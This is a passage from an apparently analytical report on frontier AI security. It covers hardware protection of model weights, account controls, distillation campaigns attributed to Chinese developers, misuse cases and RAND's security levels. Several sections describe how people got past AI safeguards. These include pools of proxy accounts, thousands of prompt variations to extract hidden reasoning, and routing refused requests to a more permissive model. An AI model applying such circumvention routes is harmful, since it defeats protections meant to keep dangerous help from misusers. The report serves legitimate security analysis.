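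CloakLM didn't measurably slow the models' answers. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per chip, and loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. These delays are short enough for a developer to accept even if the benefit is modest.

The security result is less certain. Jain and colleagues aim for "cost imposition, not secrecy", and would count CloakLM a success if rebuilding the model cost more than training a new one. An eight-hour test falls far short of showing that. A thief who has the data can work on it for months, and the weights are out of order but still readable. The attacks in the test also relied on the orderly layout that CloakLM removes. The rearranging defence in the compression study also looked promising until the researchers designed an attack specifically against it.

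Confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect weights in use, is closer to wide adoption. According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are building systems that use it to run language models for customers. Published tests mostly measure how much it slows models down. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that it reduced the output of Nvidia's H100 chips by 4 to 8%, and by less for larger workloads. On Nvidia's newer chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports speeds "almost on par" with unprotected ones after tuning. Jain and colleagues put the added delay at 10 to 20%, so the slowdown probably depends on the set-up. Some of the tests were small, such as *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which used a single chip and models of up to 30 billion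 parameters.

Speed tests don't measure whether the protection works, and researchers disagree about what it covers. The Blackwell paper describes the weights as encrypted in the accelerator's memory. Jain and colleagues write that Nvidia's hardware controls who may read that memory but leaves its contents unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow every calculation too much. If so, someone with physical access and the right equipment might still recover the weights. Jain and colleagues add that when a model runs across many machines, one machine without the protection can leave a gap in it.

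### Hardware that never releases the weights

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further with a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations. It would take in customers' requests and return answers, but it would have no command for copying the weights, even for the developer's own staff. Confidential computing depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and very few functions, so attackers would have less to exploit and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it are secure.

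Similar devices already guard cryptographic keys, but their chips are fairly simple. A weight module would need a chip as powerful as a full AI accelerator, inside a case that detects tampering and erases the module's secrets. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance good enough to stop a well-resourced state would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. Engineers would also have to design the restricted chip, a way to update it safely and a way for outsiders to verify that it is genuine. Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is "likely several years away from production readiness".

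The experts consulted ranked the module eighth in importance among ways to improve AI security, and confidential computing fourth. Neither made their list of the ten most cost-effective ways. Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation. The proposed chip runs only finished models, so developers would need other protection for weights during training.

### Testing a whole defence

No public experiment has tested a frontier developer's whole defence. Each of these studies starts partway through a theft and examines one route, but a real thief could look for the easiest route or combine several. A developer might also detect an intruder before any weights moved, or an insider might avoid the network.

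The closest thing to a full test is red-teaming the company itself, in which hired specialists try to break in. Gekker and colleagues write that commercial services can generally imitate non-state attackers and some leading state-backed groups, but that none can fully imitate the most capable states. They suggest giving testers insider credentials and physical access to partly make up for this, and having governments run some tests using their own intelligence. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells such testing and could gain from stricter requirements. The gap they describe is still plausible, because few companies would pay for a test on the scale of RAND's highest grade of attack.

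## What account data show about access controls

Most people who misuse a leading AI model do so without access to its weights. They open an account, rent one from a reseller or steal an API key, then send requests as any customer would. Developers can see this traffic, so they know far more about this kind of misuse than about attempts to steal the weights. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published much of what they had seen.

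### Checks on ordinary accounts

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It also treats Russia and Iran as unsupported regions. These regional bans keep out customers who follow the rules, but a reseller in a permitted country can pass along requests from anywhere.

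Identity checks should catch some of those resellers. According to Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can ask users to prove their identity when it detects signs of resale or an unsupported location, and it bans accounts that fail. In February, it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited these routes most often.

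Other controls are based on customers' behavior. Besides running classifiers, developers monitor accounts by comparing many requests at once, since each may look harmless by itself. Anthropic looks for accounts that share payment methods or behave in coordinated ways, and for thousands of variations on a single prompt.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI reported on 1 September that in its own tests of attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

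A developer can also release a model in stages. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limit would also hold back some legitimate security work.

### Trusted access programmes

A bank's security team and a thief might use the same words to ask an AI model to find flaws in the bank's software. Trusted access programmes deal with this by vetting users before relaxing the filters.

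Anthropic chooses the members of Project Glasswing itself, while OpenAI takes applications for its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI launched the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people who could give more proof that they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* described the April expansion as a move from a limited pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

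OpenAI introduced Daybreak, a broader cybersecurity initiative, in May. In August it added two access tiers, Blue and Red, according to WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026). OpenAI now calls the Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak Access.

| Programme or tier | Who gets in | Checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Selected organisations, about 40 companies in April 2026 | Anthropic's own selection | Mythos Preview, for finding and fixing flaws in important software |
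| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over, who do defensive security work | Identity, trustworthiness and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer refusals on defensive tasks |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved organisations with more specialised work | OpenAI's review, with closer supervision of the work | Models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for testing whether attacks would succeed |
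| Daybreak partners (OpenAI) | Sixteen named security, technology and consulting firms | Vary with the job | Blue or Red, for work on clients' systems |

OpenAI reviews each application and also considers whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. These checks can establish who someone is, but they are weaker evidence of what that person will do later. The physical key protects against account theft, because a thief who has only a member's password can't log in. OpenAI required individual members to set one up by 1 September. Because of its own error, OpenAI also asked some members to verify themselves again and did not guarantee that they would get their access back.

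The partner firms include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) reports that their clients receive the results but never the models, which limits how many people can use the models directly. But no fixed set of safeguards applies to every job, and each partner agrees the limits of the work with its client. OpenAI therefore relies partly on other companies' judgement, as Anthropic did when it left vendors to vet its contractors.

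On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Wider access can help hospitals and water companies use models they couldn't otherwise get or afford, but it also creates more privileged accounts that someone could steal or misuse.

### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Distillation campaigns are the largest recorded test of these controls. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers got around the regional ban with proxy services, which resell access to Claude through large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers.

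Distillation is an ordinary training method. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, treats it as authorised when a company distils its own models or when an open model's licence permits it. Anthropic objects to secret copying on an industrial scale through accounts that broke its rules.

Anthropic attributed the three campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax "with high confidence", using internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans.

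Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check most of this evidence. The method is still reasonable, because a proxy service can hide where requests come from, but it is harder to hide that millions of them serve the same training project.

In its September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger figures. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* gives an earlier count for Alibaba, from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators.

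| Developer accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts Anthropic mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
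| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added. At least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges were not in the count Anthropic gave the senators on 10 June. Some of these may be older exchanges that Anthropic found later, but most probably took place after it had identified the campaign and reported it to Congress. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

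The volume of requests from each account is a poor warning sign on its own. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests through its 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day, which an ordinary user could easily exceed. To detect this activity, a developer would need to notice that the accounts were connected.

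Moonshot's requests came from its own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently passed the requests to Claude, presented the answers as those of its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of the same practice. Some of these customers had entered confidential material, including working credentials for a Russian government database, and had no way of knowing that it would reach an American company.

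Some developers obtained Claude's answers without running such accounts themselves. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. Anthropic also believes MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company to collect exchanges. Checks on a buyer's account can't prevent the sale of old transcripts, so Anthropic has to find the reseller or make the transcripts less useful.

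Anthropic has tried to make it harder for users to extract Claude's internal reasoning. Claude now summarises that reasoning instead of showing it in full, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic further restricted new API accounts, after several developers had got past its earlier protections. One of those developers tested more than 12,000 variations of its approach. Anthropic blocked nearly all of them, but a few worked and the developer used those in a larger campaign. A filter that stops nearly every attempt may not be enough against someone who can keep trying and reuse whatever works.

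Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber abilities, but Anthropic's safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu gave up. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model, because its staff thought those had weaker safeguards. This is good evidence both that Fable's filters worked and that a developer can't protect an ability that its older models or its rivals still offer.

### What the accused companies say, and how much the data helped

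Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond to a request for comment sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's commerce ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

In June, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published a fuller rebuttal, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not answered Chen and Zhang's questions. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic later named too. He argued that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations aim to hold back Chinese technology. He may be right about the motive, since Anthropic supports US export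 controls and asked Congress to penalise the developers it accused. But neither point rebuts the claim about fraudulent accounts.

US agencies have made accusations that support the general account. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling frontier AI models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* adds that the agencies traced DeepSeek's activity back to at least late 2024. If so, the activity had been going on for about a year and a half by the time of the July campaign against Claude.

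According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek staff had written code to collect its models' outputs and found ways around its access restrictions. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on 30 September. OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with the companies they accuse, and the agencies may have relied on the developers' records. Still, similar reports from two rivals about separate systems are stronger evidence than either company's word alone.

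An academic paper makes Anthropic's account more plausible, though it does not confirm Anthropic's numbers. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, the paper, by eight researchers from seven institutions, suggested that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain hidden reasoning from leading US models. The paper also implicated GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, which is known abroad as Z.ai.

How much this data improved the Chinese models is much less certain. In July, after US officials accused Moonshot of copying to build Kimi K3, researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The White House had claimed that Moonshot distilled Fable. Anthropic's September report gives little support for that claim, since it describes campaigns against Opus models and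 only one attempt on Fable, which was by Zhipu.

Anthropic says its research found that fewer exchanges than these developers collected can significantly improve a model's coding, reasoning and tool use. It puts the threshold for a successful attack at roughly 10,000 useful transcripts. If that is about right, Anthropic could have blocked 99.9% of the Alibaba traffic and still let through 15 times as much as an attack needs.

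That calculation overstates the copier's gain, because exchanges differ greatly in value. Some of Zhipu's, for example, only cleaned up data it had already collected. Measuring the benefit accurately would require training the same model with and without the harvested exchanges, which only the accused developers can do for their own models. Anthropic's evidence is strong on the collection of data, fairly good on its use in training, and weak on how much of a finished model's ability came from Claude.

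### Criminals, spies and scientists

The September report also describes other kinds of misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases give some idea of how far an operation could get before the company stepped in, but they can't show how common misuse is because Anthropic picked the most notable ones.

Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another break-in, they went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. At that speed, an intruder has time for many break-ins if a developer takes three weeks to cancel a stolen key, though cancelling it may still prevent more.

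A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to build and run much of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic linked the operator to Midnight Blizzard, the group that had read Microsoft's corporate email. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator had stolen mail from at least eight organisations.

Anthropic's ban had no effect on one consultant's surveillance system in Mali because the finished system ran on local models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The consultant, who Anthropic believes worked with the state intelligence service, had used Claude to build the software, which monitored about 25 million SIM cards.

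Bans work better against activities that need the model every day. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April. Without a model, those profiles would have stopped sending messages. However, the studio was already using several providers and could look for another. Claude rarely detected the deception because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and the deception was clear only from the account as a whole.

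Banned users also come back. In May, Anthropic banned a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions hidden access to Claude, and worked with partners to shut down the networks it used. The operator returned within days. The platform's customers included researchers at military institutions, and when Claude might refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Some of the platform's traffic went through a service that doesn't retain conversations. This protects legitimate customers' privacy but leaves the developer with little to investigate.

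This platform first drew attention through a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's biological filters blocked that request, but Claude later helped edit the same project's research papers. In a separate case, a researcher studying bird flu used only older, weaker Claude models, and Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical. The filters on the stronger models seem to have reduced the help the researcher got, although the work went on for several weeks and took thousands of messages.

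Anthropic's filters largely let through two other projects, on venoms and toxins. This was by design, because the filters target known biological weapons and these projects involved new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably determine a scientist's intentions, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help. The cases support the first conclusion well. But trusted access would help only if its checks could detect false identities and reject institutions with dangerous aims, and several of these users worked at genuine research institutions.

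A wider search of 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so it would be wrong to count all 35 as biological threats, but their presence shows how porous the regional bans are.

OpenAI's reports show similar limits. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals and propagandists mostly added AI to work they were already doing, and that they increasingly used several companies' models. Each developer therefore sees only part of an operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages, but who also needed victims, payment accounts and a story, none of which OpenAI controls.

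In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026)). A refusal is better evidence of prevention than a ban because it comes before the model has helped. But the same person asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, which suggests those operations didn't depend on ChatGPT's help with planning.

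Published counts of banned accounts are poor evidence of whether access controls are improving, because the number can rise when misuse increases, when detection improves, or when one customer keeps opening new accounts. It would be more useful to know how long each account had been active and whether its owner came back, but developers give those details for only some cases.

### Eleven months without a filter

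Threat reports also depend on monitoring being switched on. The setting that disabled Anthropic's biological filters on its human feedback platforms also disabled the filters' log. Around 133 million exchanges took place without the filters between May 2025 and April 2026, when Anthropic restored them. The Next Web reported that most people on these platforms could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

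Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful touched on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world danger, partly because most conversations were short.

The search makes serious harm seem less likely, but it came too late to block anything. It also led Anthropic to correct its February 2026 Risk Report, which had overlooked these platforms and rated the risk very low. Anthropic raised the rating to low that August. Its threat reports from August and November 2025 had also missed them, because the platforms were sending no biological warnings to investigate.

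## Expert judgement on attack routes and on where developers stand

Nobody can count secret thefts of model weights, so estimates of that risk depend on the opinions of people who know how such attacks work. RAND collected those opinions for its 2024 report on model weights, and outsiders who rate a developer's security usually use the scale introduced in that report.

### How RAND built its scale

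RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs. Six worked on information security for national security bodies in government, and another six were prominent in the security industry. The other six were four independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers sorted attackers into the five grades that SL1 to SL5 are based on, then listed 38 routes an attacker could use to get closer to the weights or copy them. They found evidence that most of these routes had been used against real systems. They also included some newer routes that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few advanced state methods that several experts said were in use, although the evidence was not public. Readers can't check the claims about these state methods, but leaving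 them out would have made states look weaker than the experts believed them to be.

Only five of the 38 routes are specific to AI. Fifteen are familiar kinds of hacking, such as stealing passwords or exploiting faulty software. Seven involve physical access to equipment, and five involve people, such as bribery, blackmail or getting a spy hired. The rest include attacks through suppliers and ways of eavesdropping on a network.

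The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND showed them draft scores, revised the scores in response, and held workshops where the experts could debate. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are rough averages based partly on the researchers' judgement. RAND overruled the experts only where the evidence contradicted them, for instance if someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

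These scores are for an attack on an average technology company with ordinary security, so a high score doesn't mean that the attack would work against OpenAI or Google. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the thief meaningfully closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. But each score covers a single operation, and attackers can try again. If an attack has a one-in-ten chance of working, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed.

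Finally, RAND turned the scores into a benchmark list of measures for each level. It assigned each measure that blocks a particular route to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on that route. It then adjusted the lists with the experts, because some measures depend on others and a developer needs backups in case a measure fails.

### An old flaw and an unknown one

One of the simplest routes is to attack software that its owner hasn't updated. The manufacturer has already published a fix, and ready-made tools let people with little expertise search for machines that lack it. RAND gives the example of the breach at LastPass, a password manager, which began with media software on an employee's personal computer. The manufacturer had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. The defence is to install updates promptly, which RAND expects from SL1 onwards and more often at SL2 and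 again at SL3.

A leading state can instead build up a stock of "zero-days", flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about and so can't fix. They are expensive to find, but a state can reuse the same flaw against many targets at little extra cost. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's security by the price of breaking into it. If a way into a popular web browser costs $500,000 to find or buy, the price might deter a criminal, but it hardly matters to an intelligence agency that already has one. A developer facing such an agency has to assume that some of its defences will fail, so SL4 requires four independent layers of defence.

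The evidence for these two routes is also very different. Attacks on outdated software have a long public record, whereas RAND's experts disagreed widely about who has zero-days in large numbers. Across the whole exercise, the experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about what states can do. They also agreed more about hacking than about spies, suppliers and physical break-ins. The scale is therefore least certain at the levels where a mistake would do the most harm.

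RAND judged eight of the 38 routes to be feasible for at least one of the two higher grades of attacker but not for the three lower ones. A developer that has prepared only for criminals may have no specific defence against any of the eight. RAND also assumed that states have methods unknown to its experts, so the list probably understates what states can do.

### What SL3 adds to SL2

SL2 consists mostly of ordinary good security practice, applied everywhere. At SL3, a developer has to assume that the attacker already has some access, either as an employee or by exploiting a flaw nobody has noticed. The table gives the main differences in RAND's benchmarks.

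| Area | At SL2 | Added at SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Encrypted, on servers only, with copies tracked | Central storage under tight control, and separate devices for work on weights |
| Staff access | Physical security keys for sensitive actions | Approval by more than one person, and software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying |
| Monitoring | Logs of all sensitive actions | Staff and automated systems that look for unusual activity, and decoys to expose intruders |
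| Insiders | Training for all staff, but no defence designed for insiders | A dedicated insider-threat programme |
| Suppliers | A review of each supplier's security | Security at suppliers that matches the developer's own |
| Testing | Compulsory outside reviews and rewards for reporting flaws | Attacks by an elite outside team that can see designs and code, including simulated insider attacks |
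| Backup defences | No set number of layers | Two independent layers |

The requirement for suppliers is stricter than it looks. Anthropic's vendor platforms, which contractors used to access Mythos Preview in April 2026, would probably not have met it.

RAND stresses that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a single rating can hide a very uneven defence. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, a control that RAND introduces in hardware-enforced form only at SL4. But Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out the sophisticated insiders that RAND's SL3 covers. Anthropic would therefore rate higher if judged by its most advanced controls than by its weakest point, though a thief would be more likely to look for the weakest point.

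### Disagreement among the experts

The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more security and others slightly less. They disagreed much more about the two highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, including the most capable states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by such a state.

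The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND suggests letting more people use the weights through software that makes copying them difficult. This would protect against a careless or dishonest researcher but would make the security of that software much more important.

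Limits on outgoing data caused a "heated debate". Supporters called them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while critics called them ineffective and harmful to normal work. The later experiments on compressing stolen weights partly explain how both sides could be right, because a limit's value depends on how much a thief can shrink the file and how much bandwidth the service needs.

The most disputed measures at the higher levels were the ones that would make staff less productive. Nearly half of the people RAND interviewed worked for companies that would lose that productivity, which gave them a reason to doubt that the measures were needed. They also knew best what the measures would disrupt, so their objections deserve some weight. The experts RAND thanked include Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who in 2025 defended the company against the charge that it was breaking its own security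 policy.

Experts largely agreed that insiders were a major risk, that most other defences depend on modern, well-run infrastructure, and that confidential computing was the natural next step for protecting model weights. In mid-2024, RAND described confidential computing as not yet ready for production, but developers have since begun building it into their services.

The benchmarks are a good checklist for a security team, but they are much weaker as a forecast of whether a particular attack would succeed. Nobody has compared the scores with the results of real attacks on model weights, and too few such attacks are publicly known to make that comparison possible. The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024, before attackers commonly used AI tools.

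### Why know-how is harder to contain

In a study RAND published on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the 2024 method to know-how, which developers can't confine to a few monitored places as they can weights. The researchers identified 44 routes by which know-how could leak and defined five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five grades of attacker.

The people consulted for the study rated attacks through people, and through weaknesses in a company's own staffing and procedures, as highly feasible for every grade of attacker. Weights are different, because a developer can keep amateurs out fairly easily and concentrate on stronger opponents. An amateur who can't break into a data centre can still listen to a researcher who says too much at a conference. Many such leaks happen without an attacker, because an employee doesn't realise that something is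 sensitive.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their levels around compartmentalisation, so that few people and devices hold a complete idea. ISL1 and ISL2 are largely ordinary security practice. At ISL3, a company formally classifies its information, separates parts of its network and runs a programme against insider threats. OpenAI's "tents", which restrict discussion of a sensitive project to staff cleared for it, are one such measure.

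The two highest levels would change how researchers live and work. They could require isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, background checks to government standards, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to reduce productivity more than protecting model weights at the same level would, because a company can restrict access to a file without stopping its researchers from talking to one another.

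Whether this is worth doing depends on how long an idea stays valuable. A method that gives a lasting lead might justify a new building, but one that competitors will discover within weeks hardly would. The study leaves this choice to developers. It also lets them protect weights and know-how at different levels, for example the fourth for weights and only the second for know-how. But a company that neglects the security of its weights can't keep its methods safe, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

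The known cases don't support the assumption that thieves mainly want a company's finished models, which would make a low security level for know-how reasonable. The intruder in OpenAI's forum and Linwei Ding at Google both took technical information and no weights, though this may be partly because technical information was easier to reach.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels. This claim is tentative because their purpose was to describe what each level would require, not to inspect developers' defences.

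### Preparing for SL5

RAND expected that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. Besides an isolated network, its outline for that level includes supervising every person who enters the area where the weights are kept and mathematically verifying key parts of the hardware. The developer would make its own software and equipment or buy them only from extremely reliable sources. If an urgent fault could be fixed only by connecting an outside device to the isolated network, the developer would leave the service down.

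The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn this outline into something a company could build. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group brings together about 50 people from AI developers, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and the national security field. It aims to let US developers switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

That goal depends on work that takes much longer than six months. The first revision of the SL5 standard, from 2026, concentrates on what developers have to plan years ahead, such as building facilities, buying hardware and assembling specialist teams. A company can't easily add shielding and separate networks to a finished data centre, or replace thousands of chips because it no longer trusts their supplier. The standard is meant to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but only for developers that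 start now. It also marks requirements where a government may have to step in because private companies may not be able to match what governments can do.

Lisa Thiergart, who leads the Task Force with Philip Reiner, set out several obstacles in her talk *Security*, which FAR.AI's site dates to May 2025. She said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that many of its key technical staff are not US citizens. She said few engineers would agree to move to a remote site beside a data centre. She also thought that the strict compartmentalisation used in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much.

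These are good reasons to look for substitutes, but RAND's outline calls for protection equivalent to that of top-secret government information, and Thiergart considers several of the usual ways to achieve it unworkable. The Task Force's substitutes would have to stop the same attackers, and nobody has yet shown that they can. Thiergart also left open whether a developer could keep serving customers at SL5. RAND's outline allows for a connection to customers, but RAND thought that doing this safely would need more research.

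The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the current path, AI will automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. If it does so in early 2027, which Anthropic considers plausible, and the SL5 standard's target date holds, the most valuable models would go at least a year without the level of protection designed for them.

### Thiergart's estimate and the Financial Times report

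In the same talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 measures, while others seemed to be at a much lower level. She called this her own estimate and named no company. Her view was well informed, because through the Task Force she dealt with people who run security at these developers, but it was not based on an inspection. She also leads a campaign for much stronger security, which might incline her to rate current security harshly.

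The next public estimate came a year and a half later, on 4 December 2026, when the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. The Financial Times attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

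Brianna Rosen, a former official on the White House National Security Council, told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen has studied the companies' security practices and is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. She said that going further would mean isolating systems, controlling global supply chains more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which would slow the companies down and cost them money.

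Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, also thought that the developers could do much more. RAND had consulted her for its 2024 report, so her criticism is not entirely independent of the scale behind the rating. But she led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, and few people are better placed to judge what a capable state can do.

Neither company disputed the rating in the reported replies. According to Gupta, Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that this work required continued cooperation between companies and governments. ProtoThema also reported that Anthropic wanted more investment against advanced state-backed threats and considered protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection,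 including AI tools. A company can have many layers and still be at SL2 or SL3, so OpenAI's reply is little evidence for or against the rating.

The rating is more credible for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic admitted in August that it was weak against sophisticated insiders, which is consistent with a rating at or slightly below SL3, since that level covers insiders. The assessors may have relied on the same admission, in which case it does not independently confirm their rating, but it still comes from the company itself. OpenAI has published no comparable account of which attackers it can withstand, so its rating rests almost entirely on the newspaper's sources.

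The phrase "at or just below" is also imprecise. RAND's benchmark for SL3 contains dozens of measures, and a company would strictly fall short whether it lacked a single measure or had no working defence against insiders. RAND also allows that a developer may reach the same level of protection by other means, and assessors might disagree about whether such a developer passes. Without the assessments, an outsider can't tell how large the gap is or how easily the companies could close it.

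The leading developers may have made more progress in the eighteen months between Thiergart's estimate and this rating than a comparison of the two suggests. Both companies announced new security measures in that time, and the steps on the scale are so large that a company can improve a great deal within SL3 without coming close to SL4. The two estimates also came from different people, who may have applied the scale differently, and Thiergart was describing most frontier developers, not these two specifically.

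Thiergart, Rosen, the newspaper's sources and Anthropic agree in their estimates that a determined, highly capable state could overcome the leading developers' protection. None of them suggests that such a state has already taken the weights.

The Financial Times report appeared two days after the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. US officials added that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. According to World Journal, the two stories are linked because a hostile state that stole these discoveries, or made them itself, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. But a mathematical discovery may fit into a short document, so it is more like know-how than weights. A rating based on RAND's scale for weights therefore doesn't show how well either company protects such a discovery,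 and the levels for know-how would be a better guide.

### Scores for published policies

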